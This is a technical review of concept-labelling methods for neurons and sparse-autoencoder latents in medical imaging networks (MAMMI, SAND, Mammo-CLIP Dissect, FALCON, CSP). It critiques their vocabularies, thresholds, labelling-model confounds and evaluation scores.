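One reviewer thought that deep units often mix several concepts, so a single name would be misleading. Kim and colleagues replied that MAMMI gives more than one concept to 361 of the 1,024 units in the last hidden layer, or about 35%.

The 361 units are not necessarily polysemantic. Two words both pass the 95% cut if they fit the selected images about equally well, as synonyms do, so a unit with the names "effusion" and "fluid" may detect only one thing.

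The rule can also miss units that mix concepts. Suppose half of a unit's selected images show a pacemaker and the other half an effusion. If "pacemaker" scores 0.30 on its own half and 0.05 on the other, it averages 0.175, and "effusion" averages the same with the halves reversed. If "chest" scores 0.20 on every image, it has the highest average, and the cutoff is 0.19. Both correct names fall below it, so the unit gets only the vague name "chest". Grouping the images by similarity and naming each group separately would avoid this.

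### SAND: phrases from a language model

MAMMI's scoring rule ignores where in the image a unit responds. Sannomiya and Hotta (2025), in *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions*, criticise WWW for comparing words with a central crop of the image, which may include unrelated features. The heart, ribs and diaphragm appear in nearly every chest X-ray, so any of them could influence the name of a unit that responds only to the top of one lung.

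*SAND* (Spatially-Aware open-set Network Dissection; Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by hiding the parts of an image where the unit doesn't respond and using CLIP to compare the rest with a list of concepts. On photographs, the researchers tested SAND's names by generating pictures from them. For units in the last block of a ResNet-50, 38% of these pictures activated the unit as strongly as its top 0.1% of images, compared with 23% for CLIP-Dissect.

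The names depend somewhat on how the mask is made. When the researchers changed the setting that controls it, between 76% and 88% of the units they checked kept exactly the same name, and many of the new names were similar in meaning to the old ones. Masking could cause further problems on X-rays. A radiologist judges whether a heart is enlarged by comparing it with the width of the chest, so a mask that leaves only the heart visible removes the information needed to tell "heart" from "cardiomegaly".

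Srinivas and colleagues also applied SAND to a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays. They built the vocabulary from the class names of existing chest X-ray datasets and asked GPT-3.5, a language model, for concise radiology descriptors of each of the 14 findings in the NIH data. For atelectasis, it produced six, including "volume loss", "crowded vessels" and "mediastinal shift". They also added "No findings" for normal X-rays.

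| | MAMMI | SAND |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vocabulary | Radiologists' reports | Dataset labels and a language model |
| Form of a concept | One noun | A word or short phrase |
| Main strength | Covers whatever radiologists mention, including normal anatomy and devices | Can describe how a finding looks |
| Main gap | Adjectives and terms made of several words | Patterns unrelated to the listed findings |

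SAND's phrases suit radiology better. SAND gave the name "irregular, nodular thickening" to three units that strongly influence the output for pleural thickening, and "enlarged heart silhouette" to two that influence the output for cardiomegaly. MAMMI can't produce either name because its list contains only single nouns.

However, SAND's descriptors start from the diseases that the network was trained to predict, so most of the available names are textbook signs of those diseases. If a unit responds to a chest drain and no dataset label covers drains, SAND is likely to choose a sign of pneumothorax instead. That name would wrongly suggest that the network had learned to recognize real signs of disease. MAMMI is more likely to avoid this mistake because radiologists routinely mention drains and tubes in their reports.

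Some of SAND's names don't fit the network's outputs. Srinivas and colleagues describe a unit that strongly activates the output for atelectasis but is named "visualization of abdominal contents in chest". Another unit with much the same name is connected to consolidation. The phrase describes a hernia, which the researchers consider unrelated to atelectasis. The unit may still detect something relevant, because a collapsed lung takes up less space, so the diaphragm on that side can rise and the organs below it appear higher in the image. If the unit detects a raised diaphragm and the list has no phrase for that, the description of a hernia could be the closest match. A radiologist could probably check this by looking at the unit's top-activating images.

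## A vocabulary built with radiologists: Mammo-CLIP Dissect

Kim and colleagues extracted nouns from chest X-ray reports automatically, and Srinivas and colleagues asked a language model for descriptors. Salahuddin and colleagues, who study mammograms, wrote their list of names with two radiologists. Their method, Mammo-CLIP Dissect, modifies CLIP-Dissect by replacing its common English words with this list. It also replaces CLIP as the labelling model with Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on mammograms and reports, but keeps the SoftWPMI scoring rule.

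Mammo-CLIP Dissect examines whether training on mammograms gives a network more units named with mammography terms, how retraining for a single task changes those names, and which phrases are not assigned to any unit.

### The 763 phrases

The list has 369 mammography phrases and 394 everyday ones. The mammography phrases come from BI-RADS, the radiologists, and VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of 20,000 mammograms. VinDr-Mammo lists findings but has no written reports, so the researchers used template-based reports generated from those findings.

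In Mammo-CLIP Dissect, radiologists helped sort the mammography phrases into 22 subcategories and five broad groups that follow the order in which a radiologist works: anatomy, locations, findings, interpretations, and action or follow-up. This separates descriptions, such as the shapes of calcifications (findings), from judgements, such as "suspicious calcifications" (interpretations). Action or follow-up phrases can't describe anything in the image, so a unit's having such a name means at most that it responds to the kind of image for which radiologists recommend that action.

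The everyday words cover materials, natural things, objects and colours. They come from a list of the 20,000 most common English words, which Dorszewski, one of the researchers, and other colleagues had already sorted into categories. They are useful as decoys because a name like "goblet" is obviously wrong for a unit in a mammogram network.

Even with expert input, the list contains near-duplicates, such as "densities" and "density" or "extremely" and "extremely dense", which split SoftWPMI's probability between them. Salahuddin and colleagues also acknowledge that some phrases cannot be assessed without several views, an earlier examination, or an ultrasound or MRI scan. *MedSAE* (2025), a study of the chest X-ray model MedCLIP, avoids a fixed list because a robust medical vocabulary is hard to construct. It instead has a medical language model look at the images that activate a feature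 and summarise what they share.

### Which networks they named

Every target network in the study is an EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, and the researchers named units in an early, a middle and a late layer. They used three pairings of target network and labelling model:

| Pairing | Target network | Labelling model |
|---|---|---|
| General | EfficientNet-B5 trained on ImageNet photographs | The same network, plus a text encoder trained on biomedical text |
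| Mammography | Mammo-CLIP's image encoder | Mammo-CLIP |
| Fine-tuned | Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, retrained for one task | Mammo-CLIP |

The main probing set was VinDr-Mammo, whose test portion has 4,095 images. One experiment on implants used 84 images from EMBED, another mammogram collection.

In the mammography pairing, the target network is part of the model that labels it, so the same error can affect both. For example, if Mammo-CLIP's image encoder can't distinguish a biopsy clip from a calcification, a unit inside it would respond to both, and the encoder would also place images of clips close to the word "calcification". The unit would then get the name "calcification" with a high score. A separate labelling model that recognised clips would be more likely to expose the error.

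### When a phrase counts as found

To count the phrases a network has learned, Mammo-CLIP Dissect adapts a rule for deciding which names to trust from *From Colors to Classes* (2025). That study, which applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, gave each unit its best-scoring name, discarded the units that scored below the layer's mean, and counted the different names that remained.

Salahuddin and colleagues describe their threshold slightly differently, as the mean score over all units and all phrases in a layer. This can't be the rule that produced their results. They set the base-rate weight $\lambda$ to 1, so the score of phrase $t$ for unit $k$ in a layer of $n$ units is

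$$\mathrm{score}(t,k)=\log\frac{q_{t,k}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j q_{t,j}}$$

where $q_{t,k}$ measures how well the phrase fits the unit's top-activating images. In a layer with two units, let $q$ be 0.08 for one and 0.02 for the other. The average is 0.05, so the scores are log 1.6 ≈ 0.47 and log 0.4 ≈ −0.92, and their mean is about −0.22. The mean score can never be above zero, because an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. But the unit that fits a phrase best always scores at least zero for it. Under the rule as written, every phrase would therefore reach the threshold for some unit, and the network would miss none of the 763.

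The paper reports 465 missed phrases, so the researchers probably used the earlier study's rule. Under that rule, a phrase counts as found only if it is the best name for a unit whose score reaches the mean of the layer's best scores. "Missed" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, because a phrase that came second for fifty units would count as missed, and adding a synonym to the list could turn a found phrase into a missed one.

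To compare two networks, the researchers use the higher of their two mean scores as the threshold for both. This can create a difference in how many names pass. Suppose one network's best names score 1, 2 and 3, and another's score 3, 4 and 5. Two names from each network reach their own network's mean, but at the shared threshold of 4, the second network still has two names and the first has none. The shared threshold is fair if a higher score means a better name, but it is harder to defend when the networks have different labelling models, because their scores may not be on the same scale.

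### An implant unit and a calcification unit

Salahuddin and colleagues looked more closely at two late-layer units in the mammography network. For unit 451, they used the 84 EMBED images, half of which show breast implants. Four of the unit's top five phrases mention implants, and four of its five top-activating images show an implant.

The images alone are weak evidence. Because half of the set shows implants, a unit whose response didn't depend on them would still have four or five implant images in its top five about 18% of the time. The researchers also picked this unit as an example from a layer with hundreds of others. The paper doesn't report how often, across all 84 images, the unit responds more strongly to an image with an implant than to one without. The researchers could have calculated this, since they knew which images showed implants.

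The small probing set also changes the scoring. SoftWPMI normally uses the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, but the set had only 84, so the researchers used them all. Even images that barely activate a unit therefore count towards its name, and units can be distinguished only by the order in which they rank the images.

The order still matters because Oikarinen and Weng's weights fall from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the last. If the word "implant" has a probability of 0.1 on images with an implant and practically zero on the rest, an image with an implant multiplies the word's product by 0.102 when it comes first, compared with 0.002 for an image without one, a ratio of about 51. In last place, the factors are 0.127 and 0.03, a ratio of about 4. A unit that ranks images with implants first will therefore correctly get a higher score for "implant" than one that ranks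 them last.

The resampling test in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* could show whether the name stays the same when such a small set changes slightly.

For unit 242, the researchers used the VinDr-Mammo test set. A radiologist compared its five best phrases with its five top-activating images:

| Phrase | What the radiologist concluded |
|---|---|
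| benign skin calcification | Present in the images |
| cluster calcification | Present in the images |
| benign calcification | Present in the images |
| secretory calcification | Not present |
| stable calcification | Impossible to tell from one image |

This check is useful because it tests the adjectives separately from the noun, although it covers only the top-activating images.

### Names that follow a keyword

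"Stable", like "new" in a report, implies a comparison with an earlier mammogram, which the network never receives. One of the phrases for unit 451 was "peri-implant fluid", or fluid around an implant, which Salahuddin and colleagues say can't be seen on a mammogram. They suspect that the model gives too much weight to a keyword such as "calcification" or "implant" and too little to the rest of the phrase.

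Any bias towards a keyword comes from the labelling model's text encoder, since units in the target network never receive phrases. The encoder probably gives "stable calcification" and "benign calcification" similar vectors because they share a word. The vector for an image full of calcifications will then be close to both, and a tiny difference may decide which phrase ranks higher. If the similarities were 0.41 for "benign calcification", 0.40 for "stable calcification" and 0.05 for "goblet", only the gap between the two calcification phrases and "goblet" would be informative.

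The word "stable" might still contain some information about appearance. Radiologists often call calcifications stable when they have looked harmless for years, so a model trained on reports could associate the word with large, dense specks. A unit named "stable calcification" might then respond to such specks, but a reader couldn't tell this from the name, which refers to the patient's history.

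Other phrases on the list have the same problem. "Asymmetrically enlarged lymph node", which also appeared among the mammography network's names, requires comparing the two sides of the body. I would trust only the keyword in each of these names, and so call unit 242 "calcification" and unit 451 "implant". This loses much of the detail the phrases were meant to add. A shorter list of single words might have supported the same conclusions about these two units.

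### Phrases found and missed

The mammography network found 298 of the 763 phrases on VinDr-Mammo. Of the 465 it missed, 129 concern mammography. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| Phrases | In the list | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 369 | 240 (65%) | 129 |
| Everyday | 394 | 58 (15%) | 336 |
| All | 763 | 298 (39%) | 465 |

Mammo-CLIP Dissect states in its results section that the network captures more phrases than it misses in every broad category. This can't be true of the everyday words, and the paper's discussion section makes the claim only for the five mammography groups.

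Mammography phrases make up 48% of the list but 81% of those found, so the names are clearly not random. However, the excess may come from the labelling model rather than the target network, because Mammo-CLIP learned from mammography reports and might assign medical phrases more often whatever network it was naming. A useful control would be to name the units of an untrained network with the same labelling model and images. If 80% of those names also concerned mammography, the 81% would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned.

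Some of the 129 missed phrases differ only slightly from ones the network found. Salahuddin and colleagues removed these 75 phrases, which left 54 distinct ones. Counting the 75 as found raises the share found from 65% to 85%. This is generous in some cases, because "extremely" is a poor substitute for "extremely dense".

Twenty-four of the 54 phrases belong to ultrasound or MRI, such as "subcapsular line" and "radial folds", which describe implants. The network should miss these, since it was given only mammograms. It is less clear whether it should miss two others, "silicone" and "saline", because silicone implants usually look denser than saline ones on a mammogram. The ultrasound and MRI phrases are in effect a second set of decoys, harder than "goblet". The paper doesn't report how many such phrases the whole list contains, so readers can't calculate what share the network wrongly found,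 but "peri-implant fluid" shows that at least one could rank highly.

Six more of the missed phrases contain the word "architectural" or "distortion". Architectural distortion matters clinically, so this could be a real gap. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest the distortion is subtle and perhaps rare in the training data. However, a mammogram network can have a unit for it, since the experts in the 2018 survey named one ResNet-152 unit "architectural distortion".

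The method could also miss a distortion unit that exists. The labelling model might not recognise distortion well enough to match the phrase to the right images. Distortion may also be too rare in the probing images for the phrase to score highest for any unit. A radiologist could look for such a unit directly by ranking units by how strongly they respond to mammograms with known distortions. The paper gives no explanation for the remaining 24 phrases.

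### What fine-tuning changed

Mammo-CLIP Dissect retrained Mammo-CLIP's image encoder for four tasks. The version that detects suspicious calcifications had an AUC of 0.975, and the one that detects masses had an AUC of 0.874. The version that classifies breast density was right 86.0% of the time, and the one that predicts the BI-RADS cancer category 79.5%. The paper then counted phrases related to three of these tasks, using lists of 79 calcification phrases, 73 mass phrases and 38 density phrases.

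Training to detect masses hardly changed the number of mass phrases. Training to classify density led to slightly fewer density phrases in the middle and late layers, and training to detect suspicious calcifications led to more calcification phrases in those layers. Mammo-CLIP was the labelling model throughout, so these results reflect changes in the target network, unlike those from the comparison between the general and mammography networks.

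The shared threshold may have exaggerated the increase for calcifications. The fine-tuned networks had higher mean scores in every layer, so the shared threshold was stricter than the original network's own. The network trained on density lost density phrases even though the threshold favoured it, which makes that loss more notable. The loss is also surprising because training on density might be expected to add density names, but perhaps the network needs only a few broad features to sort breasts into four categories.

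In the late layer, both networks found the same number of phrases for suspicious calcifications. They differed in the names for calcification shapes:

| Only in the original network | Only in the network retrained on suspicious calcifications |
|---|---|
| suture calcification | calcifications in a mass |
| amorphous calcification | dystrophic calcification |
| rod-like | skin calcification |
| | diffusely scattered punctate calcification |
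| | secretory calcification |
| | rim-like calcification |
| | eggshell calcification |

The paper's text gives the totals as seven and four, but its table lists seven and three. Several of these names are also near-synonyms. Radiologists use "secretory" for calcifications that BI-RADS calls large and rod-like, so the retrained network may have the same feature as the original under a different name. "Rim-like" and "eggshell" both describe a thin shell of calcium. Without these duplicates, there are about five new kinds and two lost ones.

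Most of the new names describe benign calcifications, while the lost "amorphous calcification" is a worrying kind. Salahuddin and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off, with the network getting better at some benign findings while covering fewer important ones. They note that benign calcifications can be larger and denser, and so easier to see. Another explanation is that a network has to recognise benign calcifications to avoid calling them suspicious, so training for this task could well produce units that detect them.

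The keyword problem weakens both explanations. The two columns differ mainly in their adjectives, which the labelling model handles less reliably than the rest of the name. Salahuddin and colleagues accept that the shift may reflect a focus on the word "calcification" instead of fine details. The results are evidence that more units have calcification names after retraining, but not that these units distinguish eggshell from dystrophic calcifications. Testing that would require comparing the units' responses to images of each kind.

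### Where the dog names come from

The study's main result is that neurons in the mammography network received more mammography names than those in the general network. In the late layer, the general network's names included "Shih-Tzu", a dog breed, and "goblet". Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that the general network may not have learned to represent mammography concepts effectively, probably because it was never trained on mammograms.

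But the two pairings differ in their labelling models as well as their target networks, and either difference could explain the label "Shih-Tzu". Kopf and colleagues point out a related drawback, that CLIP-Dissect's descriptions come from a model that is itself hard to interpret.

The general labelling model may be unreliable because its image encoder learned from ImageNet photographs and its text encoder from biomedical text, and the paper describes no step that trained the two together before the mammography training that produced Mammo-CLIP. Without such a step, there is no reason for an image of a dog to be closer to "Shih-Tzu" than to "calcification". The labelling model would then give more or less arbitrary names to the neurons of any network, even one that recognised calcifications perfectly.

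An appendix reports four more pairings, which include 5,000 photographs from two small subsets of ImageNet, one of them made up of dog breeds. Together with the main experiment, they allow these comparisons between the general and mammography networks:

| Probing images | Labelling model | Which network found more phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Different for each network | Mammography |
| Photographs | CLIP for both | General |
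| Mammograms and photographs | Different for each network | Mammography |
| Mammograms | Mammo-CLIP for both | Not reported |

Only the comparison on photographs keeps the labelling model the same, and there the general network did better. Its neurons matched more *mammography* phrases than the mammography network's did, although the probing set contained no mammograms. The number of mammography phrases matched therefore does not by itself measure what a network has learned about mammography. A network with more varied responses to the images, or a higher share of names above the threshold, can have a higher count even when the names are wrong.

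The results on the mixed probing set are another reason to suspect the general labelling model. With that model, the general network had no phrases above the threshold in any category, even though the set included photographs from ImageNet, on which the network had trained. With CLIP as the labelling model, the same network had matched many everyday phrases on such photographs. Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that networks trained only on general images have difficulty forming strong associations across domains. I think the labelling model is at least as likely to be the cause, although the added mammograms and the shared threshold could also have contributed.

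The appendix therefore doesn't show whether "Shih-Tzu" was the network's error or the labelling model's. The missing experiment is the last row of the table, in which Mammo-CLIP would label the neurons of both networks using mammograms. It should be quick to run, because the researchers report that their labelling experiments took roughly 1.5 hours and have published their code. If the general network still had far fewer neurons with mammography names, the original conclusion would be much stronger, though Mammo-CLIP would still be labelling its own image encoder in one case and a separate network in the other.

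### A replication on a different classifier

Researchers at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo later repeated the main parts of the study, using Mammo-CLIP's image encoder and the same kind of curated vocabulary. They again found clinically meaningful names across the layers. This suggests that the published procedure is reproducible, but the replication is not fully independent, because two of the original study's ten authors are affiliated with the Center.

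They then applied the method to a mammography screening classifier that the Center had developed. The classifier was a ResNet101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, and learned from images alone. Its units matched the phrases less well than Mammo-CLIP's did, and more of them had everyday names. The researchers attribute this to the lack of training on text and suggest that networks trained only on images may give clinicians less interpretable explanations.

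The ResNet101 is a mammogram classifier, yet it too had more everyday names than Mammo-CLIP. Everyday names, such as the dog names, are therefore poor evidence that a network never trained on mammograms. If Mammo-CLIP was the labelling model for both networks, the result also shows that the names depend at least partly on the target network.

The ResNet101's lack of training on text is only one possible explanation for its weaker matches. Mammo-CLIP's image encoder also has an advantage because it was trained as part of the model that supplies the names. A second vision-language model, trained separately on other mammograms and reports, could show how large that advantage is. If its image encoder also matched the phrases better than the ResNet101 did, training on text would be the more likely cause.

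The replication didn't measure how accurately the ResNet101 classified the probing images. If it did badly, perhaps because the images came from different equipment than its training images, its units might have responded unusually. If it did well, then a good classifier can have units that are hard to name with this vocabulary.

In earlier work from the Center, Dahl, Holden and colleagues trained mammogram classifiers, built from pairs of ResNet101 networks, on images from Norway's screening programme. Each image had only one label and no outlines. The models could highlight suspicious regions but not describe them.

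*Exploring Concept-Based Explainability in Breast Cancer Classification* (2024), which the Center published a year before Mammo-CLIP Dissect, tried to describe what a cancer classifier detects, but without a list of phrases. It used Concept Relevance Propagation and Relevance Maximization to find the learned patterns that most influenced the classification. Most of these were common to all the types of cancer examined, but a few were specific to one type, and they agreed well with the information radiologists had recorded. This approach measures influence on the classification, which Mammo-CLIP Dissect does not. But it has no text encoder, so it can't produce a name like "stable calcification", and a person has to look at the patterns and find words for them.

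## Contrastive images in skin-lesion labelling

CLIP-Dissect and Mammo-CLIP Dissect name a unit from the images that activate it most, so whatever those images share can become the name. Suppose a unit responds to dark streaks in fingernails. Its top-activating images all show streaks, but they may also all be magnified close-ups, because that is how doctors photograph nails. "Nail streaks" and "close-up" would then fit equally well, and these images alone don't show which name is right.

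Contrastive images, which resemble a unit's top-activating images but activate it only weakly, can show whether a proposed name fits. If the top-activating images are all close-ups but other close-ups barely activate the unit, "close-up" is probably the wrong name.

### What skin photographs have in common

Dermoscopic photographs vary in many ways unrelated to disease, such as hair, magnification and equipment. *Ensuring medical AI safety* describes a ResNet-50 trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of about 25,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers grouped melanoma images by which parts of the picture influenced the network's prediction. Some of the unusual groups contained images in which the microscope had left a black circle around the lesion.

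A black circle could appear in all of a unit's top-activating images for two reasons. The unit may respond to the circle, in which case "black circle" is the right name and a useful warning about the classifier. Or the unit may respond to something in the lesion that happens to be common at a clinic whose microscope leaves a circle. To tell these apart, someone has to check whether other images with a circle also activate the unit.

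A simpler precaution is to choose more varied top-activating images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) takes the 20 images that most activate a feature and greedily picks five that differ as much as possible. MedGemma 27B, a medical vision-language model, then writes a name from these five and their metadata. The selection makes it less likely that all five images show hair when only some of the 20 do, but it can't help when all 20 do.

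### FALCON: removing words that also fit the contrastive images

In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced FALCON, a method that uses contrastive images to discard names. FALCON first crops each top-activating image to the region that matters for the unit. CLIP then searches 400 million captions for the five that best fit each crop. FALCON takes the words from these captions and scores each word by how well the captions containing it fit the images.

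For one unit, the highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). A komondor is a dog with a white, corded coat. A method that returned only the highest-scoring word would have named this unit "white".

FALCON then looks for contrastive images, which activate the unit less than average but activate all the other units in the layer much as the top-activating images do. For the komondor unit, the captions of the contrastive images also contained "white" and "dog", so FALCON discarded both words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

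In a survey covering 115 units, crowd workers preferred FALCON's words 86.4% of the time, compared with 13.5% for MILAN, a method that writes descriptions, and 0.1% for Network Dissection. However, the workers saw both the top-activating and the contrastive images, and had to choose the words that described only the top-activating ones. This favoured FALCON, which selects its words in nearly the same way.

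FALCON also leaves most units unnamed, because only about 20% of the units in the networks Kalibhat and colleagues studied responded strongly to more than ten images, the minimum for naming a unit. Many of the others responded to unrelated things, but pairs of units were often easier to name. For example, one unit responded to rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to coral and a different kind of mushroom. The images that strongly activated both showed only morels.

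Kalibhat and colleagues suggested adapting FALCON to chest X-rays by using a medical vision-language model and words from radiology reports. Kim and colleagues later compared MAMMI with such an adaptation.

Discarding whole words can remove a necessary part of a unit's name. Suppose a unit responds to dense hair, and its contrastive images show skin with a few thin hairs. The word "hair" fits both groups of images, so FALCON would discard it and might keep only "dense", which could equally describe a dark patch of pigment. Bouanani and colleagues therefore wanted a method that could lower a name's score without removing the name.

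### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Bouanani and colleagues built their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP), on SemanticLens, a 2025 method that four of the five researchers had helped develop. SemanticLens uses a labelling model to turn a unit's top-activating images into vectors, averages those vectors, and chooses the name whose text vector is closest to the average. If every image shows a close-up, the average will contain a large "close-up" component.

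CSP tries to remove such components before it chooses a name. It works in four steps.

1. It collects the images that activate the unit most. These are the positive images.
2. For each positive image, it finds the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. The labelling model measures the similarity.
3. It subtracts from each positive image's vector some or all of the part that points in the same direction as the contrastive image's vector.
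4. It adds up what remains, giving more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly, and chooses the name whose text vector has the largest inner product with the sum.

If $p$ is the vector of a positive image and $n$ is the vector of its contrastive image, both of length 1, the third step is

$$v(\gamma)=p-\gamma\,(p\cdot n)\,n$$

The inner product $p\cdot n$ is the cosine similarity of the two images. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. The contrastive image has no effect at $\gamma=0$, and at $\gamma=1$ the result has no component along $n$, the direction of the contrastive image.

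Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with two is enough to show the effect. Let the first number measure nail streaks and the second measure how much an image looks like a close-up. The positive image has $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and its contrastive image is a close-up without streaks, so $n=(0,\,1)$. Their similarity is 0.8. If the vector for "nail streaks" is (1, 0) and the vector for "close-up" is (0, 1), the scores are:

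| γ | What remains of the positive image | Score for "nail streaks" | Score for "close-up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

Without the contrastive image, the unit gets the name "close-up". With half or full subtraction, it gets "nail streaks".

The subtraction doesn't lower the "nail streaks" score here because the contrastive image shows no streaks. If that image shows a faint streak, with $n=(0.28,\,0.96)$, the similarity rises to 0.936, and full subtraction leaves about (0.34, −0.10). "Nail streaks" still scores higher than "close-up", but it has lost almost half of its score. In a real vector with hundreds of other components, a pattern weakened this way could score lower than an irrelevant one.

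Bouanani and colleagues call this problem over-projection and give an example from everyday photographs. One feature clearly responded to elephants, and its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed so much of what the animals had in common that CSP named the feature "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, CSP named it "African elephant".

Even so, strong subtraction generally worked well on photographs. Names for ResNet-50 units improved steadily as $\gamma$ rose and were best at $\gamma=1$, judged by how strongly pictures generated from the names activated the units. CSP also did better than a method, similar to a softer form of FALCON, that scores each name on the positive images and subtracts its score on the contrastive ones.

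### Naming latents on ISIC 2019

The medical experiment used sparse autoencoder latents rather than units of a convolutional skin classifier. These latents are learned features that together represent a layer's activity, with only a few active for any image. The layer belongs to WhyLesion-CLIP, a vision-language model for skin lesions that Bouanani and colleagues credit to *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024).

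The researchers tested 64 of the autoencoder's 30,000 latents, or about 0.2%. As in their photograph experiments, they chose the latents with the highest average activation. This favours latents that respond often or strongly, so the results may not apply to latents for rare findings. For each latent they used 16 positive images and 16 contrastive ones, instead of the 30 pairs in the photograph experiments, because ISIC 2019 is much smaller than ImageNet.

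WhyLesion-CLIP also served as the labelling model so, like Mammo-CLIP, it was naming its own features.

The basic list of names contained the eight diagnoses in ISIC 2019. A diagnosis is a poor name for a latent that responds to hair or a pigment pattern, so the researchers asked a language model to propose more names. The open models they had used for photographs tended to give generic, non-medical names, so they switched to GPT 5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI.

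In the prompts for photographs, the model receives a grid of nine positive images and must name three concepts, each at most four words long, that all nine share. In the contrastive version, it also receives nine contrastive images, and the concepts must be missing from them. With 200 latents and three names each, the contrastive prompt produced 529 different names, compared with 390 without contrastive images.

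Contrastive images can therefore improve a name by helping a language model propose better candidates and by helping CSP choose among them. The experiment varied both uses, so each can be examined separately.

### The simulation correlation score

For photographs, the researchers could test a latent's name by generating images that fit it. They had no suitable image generator for skin lesions, so they relied on the simulation correlation score, which measures whether a latent responds more strongly to real images that fit its name better.

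A second vision-language model, called the simulator, first estimates how well the name fits each image in a held-out set. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the latent's activations:

$$\mathrm{SCS}=\mathrm{corr}\bigl(a(x),\ \sigma(\cos(\phi(x),\phi(t)))\bigr)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the latent's activation on image $x$, and $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(t)$ are the simulator's vectors for the image and the name. The function $\sigma$ turns the similarity into a number between 0 and 1. The simulator for the skin images was DermLIP, a vision-language model for dermatology.

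In this invented example, a latent responds to only one of four images:

| Image | Activation | Similarity to "nail streaks" | Similarity to "close-up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation with activation | | 0.98 | 0 |

"Close-up" fits the fourth image as well as "nail streaks" does, but it fits the other three too, so its score is zero. The score therefore penalises incidental features if they also appear in images that do not activate the latent.

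The score also depends on what DermLIP can recognise. If DermLIP can't distinguish a streaked nail from an ordinary one, "nail streaks" will get a low score even if it is right. The score measures agreement between two models, and no dermatologist checked the names. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether such names are useful in medicine will require domain experts.

### Results

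The table gives the average score as a percentage, with its standard error over the 64 latents:

| Method | Diagnoses only | Plus names from positive images | Plus names from positive and contrastive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.49 ± 2.50 | 22.84 ± 2.22 | 22.88 ± 2.22 |
| SemanticLens | 18.34 ± 2.63 | 15.98 ± 2.59 | 20.00 ± 2.54 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.17 ± 2.93 | 18.07 ± 2.43 | 21.56 ± 2.61 |
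| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.65 ± 2.69 | 21.55 ± 2.31 | 25.33 ± 2.25 |
| Linear Explanations | 13.97 ± 2.93 | 12.89 ± 2.84 | 18.48 ± 2.15 |

The best result, 25.33%, is a correlation of about 0.25, so for a typical latent, the simulator's estimates account for roughly 6% of the variation in activation (0.25 squared). This is not very high, but it is similar to the result for photographs, where names for ResNet-50 units scored between 20% and 26% on the same measure with a different simulator.

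CSP with $\gamma=0.5$ scored 2.45 points higher than CLIP-Dissect in the last column. This difference is only slightly larger than the standard error of either score, and the paper reports no significance test for the skin images. As with MAMMI, comparing the scores latent by latent would be a more sensitive test.

CSP's lead over CLIP-Dissect doesn't depend on setting $\gamma$ to exactly 0.5. With the same list of names, CSP scored at least 23.6% at every tested value from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 22.88% for CLIP-Dissect. But CSP led only when GPT 5.2 had seen the contrastive images. With the other two lists, CLIP-Dissect did better at every tested value of $\gamma$.

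The contrastive images seem to have helped GPT 5.2 propose better names. All five methods in the table scored higher with the images (last column) than without them (middle column), although CLIP-Dissect barely improved. Without the images, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations scored lower with the additional names than with the eight diagnoses alone.

Bouanani and colleagues report that names from positive images raised the score by 12.72% on average, and that adding contrastive images increased this gain to 35.42%. These figures average each method's relative improvement, so they depend heavily on the two versions of CSP, which started from low scores. CSP with $\gamma=1$ improved by 77%, while CLIP-Dissect improved by 6%.

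### Why full subtraction failed

CSP with $\gamma=1$ did best on photographs with ResNet-50 but came last on skin images when the candidate labels were limited to diagnoses. Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the positive and contrastive images, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 across the 64 latents.

For two vectors of length 1 and similarity $c$, the length of what remains after the subtraction is

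$$|v(\gamma)|=\sqrt{1-(2\gamma-\gamma^2)\,c^2}$$

With $c=0.96$, full subtraction leaves a vector of length 0.28, and half-strength subtraction leaves one of length 0.56. A shorter vector is not a problem in itself, because halving its length halves the score of every name and leaves their order unchanged. The change in direction matters more:

| γ | Length of what remains | Similarity to the original positive image |
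|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Half-strength subtraction leaves the vector pointing in almost the same direction as the original image, but full subtraction turns it about 74 degrees away and leaves only the small difference between two similar images. Some of that difference may be the pattern the latent responds to, and the rest may be lighting, skin tone or the position of the lesion.

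Adding up many pairs should reduce this problem, because differences in lighting vary from pair to pair and partly cancel out, while the pattern appears in all the positive images. Less of the irrelevant variation cancels out with 16 pairs per latent than with 30.

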